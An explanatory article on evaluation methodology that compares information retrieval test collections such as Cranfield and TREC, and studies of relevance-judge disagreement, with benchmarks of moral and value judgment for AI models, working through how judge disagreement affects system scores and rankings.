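# Building benchmarks of moral and value judgment with lessons from information retrieval test collections

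## What is a test collection, and what does a moral benchmark share with it?

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, search needs and relevance judgments that researchers use to compare search systems. A relevance judgment is a person's decision about whether a document answers a search need. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have used test collections since the 1960s. From the start, they have had to cope with frequent disagreement between people judging the same documents.

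A value-judgment benchmark does a similar job for AI models. It contains a set of cases, such as dilemmas or questions about right conduct, with judgments from people or sometimes from other models. Researchers use it to score how AI models answer moral or value questions. As with test collections, the judges disagree, and the practical worry for both is whether the ranking of systems would stay the same with different judges. Here, a system is the search engine or AI model being ranked, a judge is the person or model supplying judgments, and an answer key is one complete set of judgments.

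### The Cranfield design

The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, who wanted to know which way of indexing technical papers worked best. He thought it was not enough for each group to test its own method. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, reports that Cleverdon's first large test used 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it returned that paper.

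For the second test, Cranfield II, Cleverdon cut the number of documents and put the effort into judging their relevance. He took 1,400 papers from the reference lists of about 200 recent research articles and wrote to each article's author. The author supplied a question summing up the problem the article addressed and rated the article's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to it. Students then checked every document against every question, and the authors ruled on any other documents the students thought might be relevant. Sanderson counts 221 questions in the finished collection, while Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, counts 225. With either count, the judgments covered every pair of question and document, more than 300,000 in all.

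Cleverdon chose a single answer key for everyone to share because of a problem in an earlier comparison of two library catalogues, published in 1956. Each of the two competing groups had judged relevance for itself, and their judgments came out quite different because one group read the requests more liberally. The shared key avoided this disagreement but did not settle which reading of a request was right.

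Voorhees sets out the design's simplifying assumptions in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. A document counts as relevant if it is on the right subject, whether or not it is useful. Its relevance does not depend on what the searcher has already read, and the searcher's need never changes. The design also assumes that the collection's builders know every relevant document and that one set of judgments represents the whole population of users. The last assumption is the hardest to justify for a moral benchmark.

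### How TREC builds a collection

By 1990 commercial services were searching millions of documents, while the larger shared research collections of the 1980s held perhaps 12,000 abstracts. In 1991 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a larger one for a DARPA project. NIST proposed opening the collection to everybody and holding a yearly workshop around it, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Sanderson credits Donna Harman and her colleagues at NIST with seeing that research groups would do much of the work unpaid if they got the documents and topics at little or no cost.

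The classic TREC cycle starts with topics, each a written statement of a search need. NIST's judges draft candidates, test them on the documents, and discard those that seem to have too many or too few relevant documents. A finished topic has a number, a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative with the criteria for relevance. Topic 200, for example, concerns the effect of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry. Under its narrative, the effect may be good or bad, and the industry includes dyeing, spinning and research.

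The participating groups then run their search engines and send back their results. A run is one system's output: for every topic, a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents. Nobody could read all the documents for all the topics, and a random sample would not help, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of manageable size would contain almost none. TREC therefore uses pooling, an idea that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen put forward in 1975. For each topic, the pool is the union of the top results of the participating runs, usually the first 100 from each. The judge reads the pool and nothing else, and the scoring program treats every document outside it as not relevant. The bet is that many different search engines, each putting its best guesses first, will between them catch most of what matters. (A system that works unlike the ones that filled the pool may lose by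 this rule.)

Where possible, the person who wrote the topic also judges its pool. The documents are sorted by identifier, so the judge cannot tell how highly any system ranked them. The judge marks each document as relevant or not, with instructions to count the whole document as relevant if it contains one relevant passage, however short.

Scoring is then mechanical. The most common measure in TREC's early years was average precision. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system ranks one of them first, another third, and misses the last. At rank 1, the only document so far is relevant, which gives 1. At rank 3, two of the three documents are relevant, which gives 0.67. The missed document counts as 0. The average of these three figures is 0.56. The system's score is the mean of these averages over all topics, and NIST ranks the runs by that score.

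*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the TREC-8 collection from 1999, which has about 525,000 newspaper articles and government documents and 50 topics, or some 26 million pairs of topic and document. Forty-one groups submitted 129 runs. The judging budget allowed only 71 of these to contribute documents to the judging pools, although all 129 received scores. The judges read 86,830 documents, about a third of one percent of the possible pairs. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) puts the labour at more than 700 hours, or roughly half a minute per document, and the cost at about $15,000.

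### Three forms of moral benchmark

Benchmarks of moral and value judgment have no common organiser like NIST, and their builders have settled on several formats. Three are common.

In the oldest type of moral benchmark, each case has one correct verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early work as a prediction problem, in which a model does well if it reproduces human moral judgments. Its examples are the ETHICS benchmark and Delphi, a model that drew on the Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced verdicts. Some of these benchmarks derive the verdict from rules. In MoralChoice, one of the datasets that *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws on, annotators mark whether each possible action breaks any of ten rules of common morality, such as "Do not kill". Other benchmarks take the verdict from a vote. On the Reddit forum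 r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was in the wrong. One post asks whether the writer was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. If most commenters side with the writer, "not at fault" becomes the correct answer, and a model that blames the writer gets no credit. The format works less well when rules conflict. MoralChoice includes cases in which both actions break a rule, such as respecting or refusing a relative's wish for assisted suicide, and in these cases the rule labels alone don't determine the correct verdict.

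In a second form, the model has to match **a distribution of human verdicts**. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took posts from the same forum but kept all the votes: 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, or about 32 each. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments and compared the shares of "acceptable". Suppose 18 of 30 people find the refusal to pay acceptable, and the model answers "acceptable" 27 times out of 30. The shares are 0.60 and 0.90, so the gap is 0.30. Under a majority-vote key the same model would get full marks for this case, since most people also answered "acceptable". The choice of format can thus decide whether a model looks good or bad, even when the judgments are the same. In the study, the models matched people closely on dilemmas where people agreed, and less closely where people were divided.

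In the third form, judges **compare or grade the models' outputs**. For *Language Model Council* (2024), 102 recruits read pairs of responses to a dilemma and picked the better one, with about 11 people rating each response. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses a looser set-up, in which a participant chooses a topic, chats with two anonymised models at once, sending each message to both, and then names a winner or a tie on five dimensions.

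*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, uses yet another grading method. In one dilemma, the government will ban a pesticide dealer's highly toxic family products within three months. The farmers do not want the alternative, the father calls the change a betrayal, and the other dealers threaten a boycott. The tested model describes what it would do in its own words. Two judge models then match its answer to one or more of four prepared actions and count how many of the scoring points for each matched action it covers. Each action has about 13 points, and an answer that covers 9 of 13 earns 69 out of 100 before the actions are weighted. Human annotators shaped this answer key in advance, but no human reads the tested model's answers.

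### How far the parts correspond

| Test collection | Value-judgment benchmark | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Case | The writer of a topic usually judges it; a dilemma has no such owner |
| Document | Candidate answer | Documents exist before the search; a model may write a new answer each time |
| Relevance judgment | Moral verdict | The verdict may concern the case itself and not anything a model produced |
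| Pool | Choice of cases | Systems fill the pool; benchmark builders choose the cases |
| Run | One model's answers to all cases | The answers can change with the wording of the prompt |

The first row matters most for disagreement. When a TREC judge wrote the topic, that judge's opinion has a special claim because the information need was theirs. A second judge is guessing at what the first one wanted. Nobody's opinion has that special claim on the question of the brother's tuition. The person who posted it is a party to the quarrel, and the commenters are not trying to guess what the poster would say.

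The second row affects how much human judging each new system needs. Once a judge has marked a TREC document relevant, that judgment can be reused for every search engine that returns the document. Benchmarks with fixed verdicts, or with a fixed distribution of verdicts, keep this advantage because a program can score a new model's answers to the old cases. Where people compare free-text answers, each new model writes new text that somebody has to judge. But this third form is closest to TREC in another way, since its judges look at what the systems returned, whereas the Reddit commenters never saw a model's answer.

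The analogy is weakest between pools and the choice of cases. Both determine what gets judged, and both can favour some systems over others. But a pool selects documents within a topic, while choosing cases is more like selecting the topics themselves, and a benchmark's builders may use a model to help. Russo and colleagues began with 22,451 posts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite them so that other models could not recall the original thread, then kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave one model a large influence over which dilemmas were kept.

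As for the last row, it is harder to say exactly what is being tested with an AI model than with a search engine. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small surface edits to a dilemma had limited effect on models' verdicts. Changing the story's point of view shifted the blame, and changing the format of the request, such as whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, shifted it even more. Strictly speaking, then, the ranking is of models together with their prompts.

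### Scores and rankings

The best fully automatic run at TREC-8 had a mean average precision of 0.33. That score means little on its own because it depends on the documents, the judges and above all the topics. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, notes that what people ask affects the results more than which system they use. The size of the collection also matters. Sanderson recounts a TREC exercise in which seven groups searched a 20-gigabyte collection and a 2-gigabyte part of it. The share of relevant documents among the first 20 results was on average 39% higher on the large collection, because it contained more relevant documents.

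For the same reason, nobody can measure progress by comparing one year's TREC scores with the next year's. The group behind SMART, a long-running experimental search engine, avoided this problem by keeping a frozen copy of its system from each of the first eight TRECs and running every copy on every collection. On each collection, the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Test collections are built for this kind of comparison, between systems on the same test. Retrieval researchers have mostly accepted that scores change when the judges change, because they found that the ranking of the systems usually doesn't change much.

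Moral benchmarks cannot rely on rankings alone as comfortably as test collections can. A company choosing between two models needs to know only which is better. But a hospital or a regulator may want to know whether a model's advice is acceptable at all, and they cannot learn this from even a perfectly stable ranking, since every model on the list might fall short.

The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs in the same order and *D* the number in opposite order, and there are no ties, then

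tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. A swap is a pair that changes order when the answer key changes.

Suppose one answer key ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E, and a second key ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Of the ten pairs of systems, nine keep their order and only B and C swap, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. If the second key had instead moved only E, from last place to first, four pairs would have changed order and tau would be 0.2.

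When many systems are ranked, tau can be high even though many pairs are reversed. Among 28 systems there are 378 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 means about 19 of them are reversed. When few systems are ranked, tau is coarse because each swap changes it a lot. Voorhees and colleagues warn about this, and also point out that systems with almost equal scores can trade places for no meaningful reason and lower tau. Plain tau also counts a swap the same wherever it occurs in the ranking, though Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, mentions variants that give more weight to the top. The human study in *Language Model Council* covered nine models, which make 36 pairs, so two swaps would put tau at 0.89. Those could be two near-ties at the bottom of the ranking, or the third-placed model overtaking both of the models above it.

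## Do rankings of search systems survive when judges disagree about relevance?

Researchers can test whether rankings survive disagreement by running a re-annotation study. They have other people judge the same documents, score the same systems with the new judgments, and compare the two rankings. This takes about as much work as the original judging, so they have rarely done it. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, counted only seven studies of how disagreement affects results, compared with hundreds of retrieval tests since Cranfield. In most of the seven, the ranking barely changed. But some of the early studies ranked only two or three systems, and in more recent work the ranking has sometimes been less stable.

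### The first studies

Retrieval researchers had worried about disagreement since the failed catalogue comparison of the early 1950s, published in 1956. Two groups judged which documents were relevant, and each accepted some more after reviewing the other's choices, but they still agreed on only 30.9%. Critics of the later Cranfield tests asked why anyone should trust results based on such judgments.

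Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton, who led the work on SMART, gave the first answer in *Relevance Assessments and Retrieval System Evaluation* (1968). Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library and information science, and each judged which abstracts were relevant to their own queries. Each then did the same for six queries that someone else had written. The writers and the second judges agreed on about 30% of the relevant documents. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques with four answer keys: the writers' judgments, the second judges' judgments, the documents that both had accepted, and the documents that either had accepted. The three techniques ranked in the same order under all four keys. Lesk and Salton concluded that differences between judges do not change average results significantly.

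Three techniques make only three pairs, though, and if the techniques are far apart in quality, almost any sensible key will rank them alike. Cleverdon's own check was harder to pass. He wanted to know whether the surprising results of Cranfield II had depended on who judged relevance, so he had three experts in aerodynamics judge the documents for 42 of the questions again. He then ranked 19 index languages, which are ways of describing documents for searching, under each expert's judgments. Cleverdon, in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, reports that the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.921. (The coefficient may not be Kendall's tau, and other rank correlations usually come out higher than tau on the same data.)

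Robert Burgin's 1992 study used judges with more varied backgrounds. The collection held 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 queries. The researcher who wrote the query, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer each provided a set of judgments. Saracevic puts the agreement between the sets at 40%, while Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, list it as 0.49. Burgin compared six ways of representing the documents. Their performance averaged over all 100 queries did not differ noticeably from one set of judges to another, but their performance on individual queries often did. A benchmark with only a handful of cases therefore can't rely on the stability Burgin found in the averages.

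Two of the less well-known studies found exceptions. In 1979, T. V. Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of thirty on 60 electrical engineering queries. The ranking of seven document representations stayed the same apart from one change. In 1996, Peter Wallis and James Thom compared two search techniques on seven queries, and the order of the two depended on the answer key. Their scores were close under every key, so a small difference in judgments could change the order, but with only two systems, one swap reverses the whole ranking.

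### Voorhees's experiment

None of this work had used a collection as large as TREC's, with dozens of competing systems and a pool that covered only a small part of the documents. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees tested whether the earlier result held for TREC. She had presented a first version of the paper in 1998.

The main experiment used TREC-4, from 1995. The person who wrote each topic, called its primary judge, had already judged its pool of documents. Two others then assessed a sample from that pool without consulting each other. The sample contained up to 200 documents that the primary judge had marked relevant and 200 marked not relevant. NIST counts 14 judges, some of whom judged more topics than others. Voorhees reports 48 topics, but later papers say 49 or 50. Only the primary judge assessed documents outside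 the sample, so the experiment could not measure disagreement about them.

Voorhees measured agreement by overlap. If *A* and *B* are the sets of documents that two judges marked relevant, then

overlap = (documents in both *A* and *B*) / (documents in *A*, *B* or both)

Suppose one judge marks 60 documents relevant, another marks 50, and 40 documents are marked by both. Together they marked 70 different documents, so the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57. The measure ignores documents that both judges rejected. In a pool where most documents are irrelevant, counting those would make almost any two judges appear to agree.

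For TREC-4, the overlap between two judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, depending on the pair, and the overlap among all three was 0.30. This means that any two judges agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. The judges were NIST's own and worked from the same written topics.

To test how this disagreement affected the ranking, Voorhees built new answer keys by picking one of the three judges for each topic, such as the primary judge for topic 1 and a secondary judge for topic 2. With 48 topics, there are 3^48 possible keys (about 8 × 10^22), and NIST could have ended up with any of them if it had assigned its judges differently. Voorhees drew a random sample of these keys and ranked the runs by mean average precision under each. She also built two extreme keys. In the union key, a document counts as relevant if any of the three judges accepted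 it, as if one very lenient person had judged everything. In the intersection key, it counts only if all three accepted it, as if one very strict person had judged everything.

Rankings from different keys were very similar, with a mean tau of 0.938 according to NIST. Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012), who later got much the same result with student judges, report in *Overview of EIREX 2010* that Voorhees's values ranged from 0.841 to 0.996. Saracevic counts 33 runs in the experiment, or 528 pairs. A tau of 0.938 means that about 16 of these pairs changed order between two keys, and at 0.841 only about 42 did. NIST adds that the results were similar with other query sets, effectiveness measures and kinds of judges, and when a group's opinion replaced a single judge's.

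Because tau does not separate near-ties from clear differences, Voorhees also looked at each pair of systems separately. Both systems are scored with every key in the sample, and the probability of a swap is the fraction of keys under which the system that wins less often comes out ahead. If system A is ahead under 9,700 of 10,000 keys and system B under 300, the probability is 0.03. At the maximum of 0.5, each system is ahead under half the keys, so the winner depends on which judges happened to be chosen. Comparing this probability with the average gap between the two scores shows how large a gap must be to be reliable. Voorhees found that swaps occurred, but with relatively low probability.

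A second experiment addressed the objection that NIST's judges share the same training and working methods. For TREC-6, people at the University of Waterloo in Canada judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics, independently of NIST. Voorhees then ranked 74 runs under NIST's judgments, Waterloo's, and the union and intersection of the two, and drew the same conclusion as she had from TREC-4.

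Later papers often quote a single overlap or a single tau for "Voorhees" without separating the two experiments. The figures fit together as follows.

| Figure | What it measures | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.49 | Overlap between two judges | TREC-4 |
| 0.30 | Overlap among all three judges | TREC-4 |
| 0.938 | Mean tau between rankings | TREC-4 |
| 0.33 | Overlap between NIST's and Waterloo's judges, according to Saracevic | TREC-6 |
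| 0.36 and 0.890 | Overlap and tau, according to Parry and colleagues | Probably TREC-6 |

Parry and colleagues do not say which of the two experiments the figures in the last row describe. It is probably TREC-6, because they list the figures for topics with titles and long narratives, and the TREC-4 topics had only a short description. If the tau of 0.890 does belong to TREC-6, judges from another institution changed the ranking of systems slightly more than a second set of NIST judges had. The difference is small, and roughly what one would expect.

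### Answers to questions, and documents in other languages

TREC-8, in 1999, included a test of systems that answer questions. This is closer to how people now use AI models, because the judge decides whether a response answers the question, not whether a whole document is on the subject. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that judges still had legitimate differences of opinion about what counted as an answer.

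Three people judged the responses to each of 198 questions, so picking one judge per question gives 3^198 possible keys. According to the NIST slide *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*, the researchers generated about 100,000 of these, along with four combined keys: a union, an intersection, a strict majority vote, and an adjudicated key in which somebody had settled the disagreements. Another slide in the series, *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, gives a mean tau of 0.963, or about 15 swaps, between the rankings from two one-judge keys. Between the rankings from a one-judge key and the adjudicated key, the mean was 0.956, or about 18 swaps. These figures imply about 820 pairs of systems, which is the number that 41 systems would form. Settling the disagreements case by case therefore gave nearly the same ranking as using one person's judgments for each question.

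The result was less clear in NeuCLIR, TREC's 2022 track on cross-language search, where systems received topics in English and had to find news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track*, had a second NIST judge go through the pools of 12 topics in Chinese, 8 in Persian and 8 in Russian. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

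| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics judged twice | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Runs ranked | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Kappa, relevant or not | 0.557 | 0.151 | 0.541 |
| Tau, ranking by mean average precision | 0.883 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| Tau, ranking by recall in the first 100 results | 0.881 | 0.509 | 0.561 |

(Recall is the share of all the known relevant documents that a system finds.)

The Persian judges hardly agreed about which articles were relevant. In Lawrie and colleagues' label counts, the official judge marked 90 articles as somewhat or very valuable, and the second judge gave only 11 of them either grade. By Voorhees's formula, the overlap is below 0.1, compared with roughly 0.4 for both Chinese and Russian. The 60 runs in the ranking make 1,770 pairs. A tau of 0.652 means that about 310 of these pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.509 means that about 435 did, or a quarter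 of all pairs.

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order of systems "may not change much" with a different judge, but warn that using so few topics adds a lot of random variation. Their conclusion seems fair for Chinese but is optimistic for Persian, where a second judge would reorder the ranking too much for it to be a reliable way to choose between two middling systems. It is unclear how much of the instability comes from the disagreement itself. The Russian judges agreed about as well as the Chinese ones, yet the Russian rankings were clearly less stable. Eight topics may be too few for differences between judges to average out.

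### A modern collection judged again

Most of the collections in these studies had written criteria for each topic and asked judges only whether a document was relevant, which both help judges agree. Many newer collections have neither feature. Parry and colleagues therefore repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, one of the collections researchers use most to test neural search systems, which estimate relevance with trained language models. Each of its 43 topics is just a query from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and its documents are 8.8 million short passages. Judges grade a passage as perfectly relevant (3), highly relevant (2), related (1) or non-relevant (0).

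Eight academics who work on retrieval served as the new judges, two for each topic, and the official judgments served as the primary judge's. The new judges assessed every passage with an official grade of 1 or more and a sample of those graded 0, about 1,125 judgments per person. They had the official definitions of the grades but did not see the official grades. Because some queries needed special knowledge, they could read up on a subject with a search engine that Parry and colleagues had chosen to avoid turning up the original judgments.

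Agreement between the judges was low. Parry and colleagues measured it with a three-judge version of kappa, grouping each of the four pairs of new judges with the official judge. Kappa was between 0.17 and 0.28 on the four-grade scale, and between 0.31 and 0.44 when they reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The new judges tended to be stricter than the official one, often grading a passage one grade lower. They also agreed more with each other than with the official judge, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that judgments depend on the conditions under which people make them, not just on personal opinion.

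Some disagreements arose because judges interpreted the query differently. In a pilot study, "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to the phrase or to the film of that name. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types, and rejected nearly everything. Kappa for this topic was 0.06. On other topics, the judges had the same idea of the searcher but still disagreed. Both judges of "is cdg airport in main paris" required a distance or a travel time for the top grade, but only one accepted passages that merely placed the airport near Paris as related. Kappa was 0.08. Judges also disagreed about passages on "do goldfish grow" that referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some thought the meaning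 was clear from the context, while others would not accept a passage that did not make sense on its own.

Parry and colleagues then tested how much a written narrative would help judges agree. They picked three topics, on which agreement had been low, medium and high, and wrote two narratives for each. Half of the judges graded the passages under one narrative and half under the other. Agreement still depended heavily on the topic. Kappa was 24% higher on the medium-agreement topic than on the low-agreement one in one group of judges, and 46% higher in the other. From the medium-agreement topic to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. Parry and colleagues conclude that the main source of disagreement is the ambiguity of the query's own wording, regardless of the narrative. They also say that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but these percentages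 compare different topics, not the same topic with and without a narrative. With only three topics, the test is suggestive at best, but it casts doubt on the hope that clearer instructions would remove most of the disagreement.

To rank the systems, Parry and colleagues used nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Average precision treats all relevant documents alike, while nDCG gives more credit for higher grades. Each result earns its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its rank:

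DCG@10 = sum over ranks *i* = 1 to 10 of grade(*i*) / log2(*i* + 1)

Dividing this by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose a query has only two useful passages, with grades 3 and 2, and a system puts them at ranks 1 and 3. Its DCG is 3/1 + 2/2 = 4. The best possible order puts them at ranks 1 and 2, which gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. So the system's nDCG is 4/4.26, or 0.94.

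Despite all the disagreement, the rankings were close to those of the official key. With keys made entirely from the new judges' grades, the mean tau was 0.879. With Voorhees's method, in which the official judge is one of three who can be drawn for each topic, it was 0.897. The second figure is a little higher partly because every mixture includes some official judgments. Both are lower than the 0.938 of TREC-4 but about as high as the figure for TREC-6, on a collection where judges had much less information to work from.

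### The systems that moved

The systems that moved most in the rankings were those built on large language models or trained to copy the output of one. Older neural systems moved up or down, but not significantly, and many lexical systems, which match the words of the query, kept their places. When Parry and colleagues plotted swap probability against the gap in scores, as Voorhees had done, the pairs that swapped often despite a large gap tended to include one system based on a large language model and one smaller neural system. These swaps are worse than swaps between nearly tied systems, because a reader of the official results would have taken the gap for a real difference.

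One of these systems, RankGPT, uses an OpenAI model to put a list of candidate passages in order. When GPT-4o did this with candidates from BM25, a standard word-matching formula, the system dropped significantly under the new judges. It held its place better when the candidates came from ColBERT, a neural system. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, frequently rose. Parry and colleagues suspect that models which read a whole list are affected by the order in which the candidates arrive, and they point out that RankZephyr's training was meant to reduce this. They also worry that researchers, who have spent years developing systems against this one collection and choosing the methods that score well on it, may have fitted them to the opinions of its original judges. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it shows that the mean tau can be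 almost 0.9 while there are large movements among the systems people most want to compare.

### Scores changed more than the order did

Urbano and colleagues report that in the TREC-4 experiment, a run's mean average precision varied by 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the answer key, while scores ranged from 0 to 0.4. A run that scored 0.30 with one set of judges might have scored 0.22 with another. The ranking survived because the scores of different runs tended to rise and fall together. In the 2019 collection, most systems scored lower under the new judges than under the official ones.

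Since judges disagree, no system can be expected to reach a perfect score. Voorhees and Parry and colleagues both estimated how high a person would score by treating one judge's choices as a search system's output and scoring them against another judge's. At TREC-4, people scored this way reached about 65% precision at 65% recall. About two thirds of the documents one judge picked were relevant according to another judge, and about a third of the documents the second judge considered relevant were missing.

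For the 2019 collection, Parry and colleagues sorted each topic's passages by the average grade from its two new judges. Scored against the official judges' grades, this order reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81. Using the lower of the two grades gave 0.76, and using the higher gave 0.79. The best search systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues knew of none above 0.81, and suggest that a system scoring higher might have learned the official judges' preferences rather than how to search better. However, these scores cover only the first 10 results. The first 100 results in the judges' order contained 86% of the relevant passages, compared with 67% for the best GPT-4o system, even after the researchers removed every unjudged passage from that system's list.

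A score of 0.80 on this scale is about what a competent person gets when another competent person does the judging, so it does not mean that a system is four fifths of the way to an ideal search engine. The same system would probably get a different score from a third judge. The ranking of systems depended much less on who judged, and it stayed largely the same in most of these experiments. The clearest exceptions were NeuCLIR's Persian topics and the language-model systems of 2025.

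## Why can low agreement leave a ranking intact, and when does it fail to?

Voorhees found a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings even though her judges often disagreed. Their agreement was probably lower than her figures suggest, because her second judges read a sample that heavily over-represented documents already marked relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) extrapolates from the sample to the whole pool, which lowers their overlap with the original judge from 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.30 and 0.35. Even so, the runs' scores rose and fell together when the judge changed, and simple algebra shows how that can happen.

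### Errors that affect every system alike

Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no labels, and a system gives the right answer with probability *p*. A careless judge flips each label with probability *e*, whatever the systems answered. The system now gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, and also when it is wrong and the label has flipped:

expected score = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*)

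With *e* = 0.2, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.68, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.62. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but the better system stays ahead, as it does for any *e* below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every system scores 0.5, and above that the order reverses.

Two judges like this would look unreliable. If half of the true labels are "yes", they agree on 68% of the cases, which gives a kappa of 0.36 and an overlap of 0.52. Real relevance judges often agree about as poorly. But because random errors shrink the gap to 60% of its original size, a benchmark needs nearly three times as many cases to show it equally clearly, assuming that scores vary as much from case to case as before.

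Real judges don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, therefore give a judge two accuracy rates: *r* on relevant documents and *n* on irrelevant ones. If *p* is the share of a system's results that are truly relevant, the share that the judge marks relevant is

(1 − *n*) + *p*(*r* + *n* − 1)

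This is still a straight line in *p*, so the order holds as long as *r* + *n* is greater than 1. In the extrapolated TREC-4 figures, one of the second judges confirmed about 51% of the documents the original judge had called relevant (*r*) and 95% of those called irrelevant (*n*). If we treat the original judge as correct, two systems with 40% and 30% relevant results would score about 24% and 19% under the second judge, so the better system would still rank higher.

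Goldberg and colleagues applied their formula to eBay's product search. Two samples of results, taken about ten days apart, scored 0.626 and 0.639, which looked like a significant improvement (p = 0.011). An in-house expert then rechecked 143 judgments and found that the judges had been right on 73% of the relevant items and 80% of the irrelevant ones. Correcting for these error rates raised the scores to 0.805 and 0.828. But 143 judgments give only a rough estimate of the judges' accuracy. When Goldberg and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.84, and they concluded that the improvement was illusory.

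That conclusion is too strong if the judges were equally accurate on both samples, because a shared error rate can change the size of the gap but not its sign. The concern is valid if their accuracy differed, and Goldberg and colleagues say that the contractor may have used different people the second time. Suppose all judges correctly reject 80% of irrelevant results, but system A's judges recognise only 70% of relevant results while system B's recognise 90%. If 60% of A's results and 55% of B's are truly relevant, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.585, so the worse system scores higher. A shared answer key prevents this error. A benchmark in which people grade newly written answers is still open to it if one model's answers are graded months after another's.

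### Random and structured disagreement

A high rate of agreement does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Suppose A gets 80 of 100 cases right and B gets 70. A second judge disputes ten labels, all on cases where A was right and B was wrong. Under the second judge's key, A has 70 right and B has 80, so the ranking reverses even though the two judges agree on 90% of the cases. The careless judge who flipped 20% of the labels at random disagreed more often but did not change the expected order.

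Disagreement is random if it is unrelated to which system gave the answer, and structured if it systematically favours some systems over others. To see how each behaves as a benchmark grows, we can write the judged score of one system on one case as a sum:

score = system quality + case difficulty + group tilt + noise

System quality is the average score the system would get from judges who favor no system. Case difficulty raises or lowers every system's score equally. The group tilt is the extra credit that a group of judges tends to give this system. Noise is everything else, including judges' lapses and cases that happen to suit a system.

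When A and B answer the same cases, the difficulty of the cases and the judges' general strictness cancel out of the difference between their scores. The remaining difference consists of quality, tilt and noise, and averaging over more cases reduces only the noise.

Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B on a 100-point scale, and the difference between them on a single case has a standard deviation of 50 points. (This is roughly the standard deviation if each answer scores 0 or 100 and exactly one of the two is right on a quarter of the cases.) The standard error of the average difference is 50 divided by the square root of the number of cases, so it is 5 points with 100 cases and 1 point with 2,500. If the judges come from a group whose judgments shift the average difference 3 points towards B, the expected result is a 1-point lead for B, however many cases there are.

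| Cases | Standard error | Chance that B comes out ahead, no tilt | Chance that B comes out ahead, 3-point tilt to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 34% | 58% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 98% |

With 100 cases, noise hides both A's real advantage and the judges' tilt. With 10,000, the result is nearly certain, but it depends on who the judges are. Recruiting more judges from the same group would not help, since they would have the same tilt.

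The same reasoning helps explain why TREC's rankings remained stable. TREC-4 divided its topics among 14 judges. If one judge happened to prefer the results of a certain kind of system, this affected only that judge's topics, and another judge's opposite preference could offset it. Averaging reduces the effect of individual preferences when they point in different directions, but it doesn't remove preferences that the judges share.

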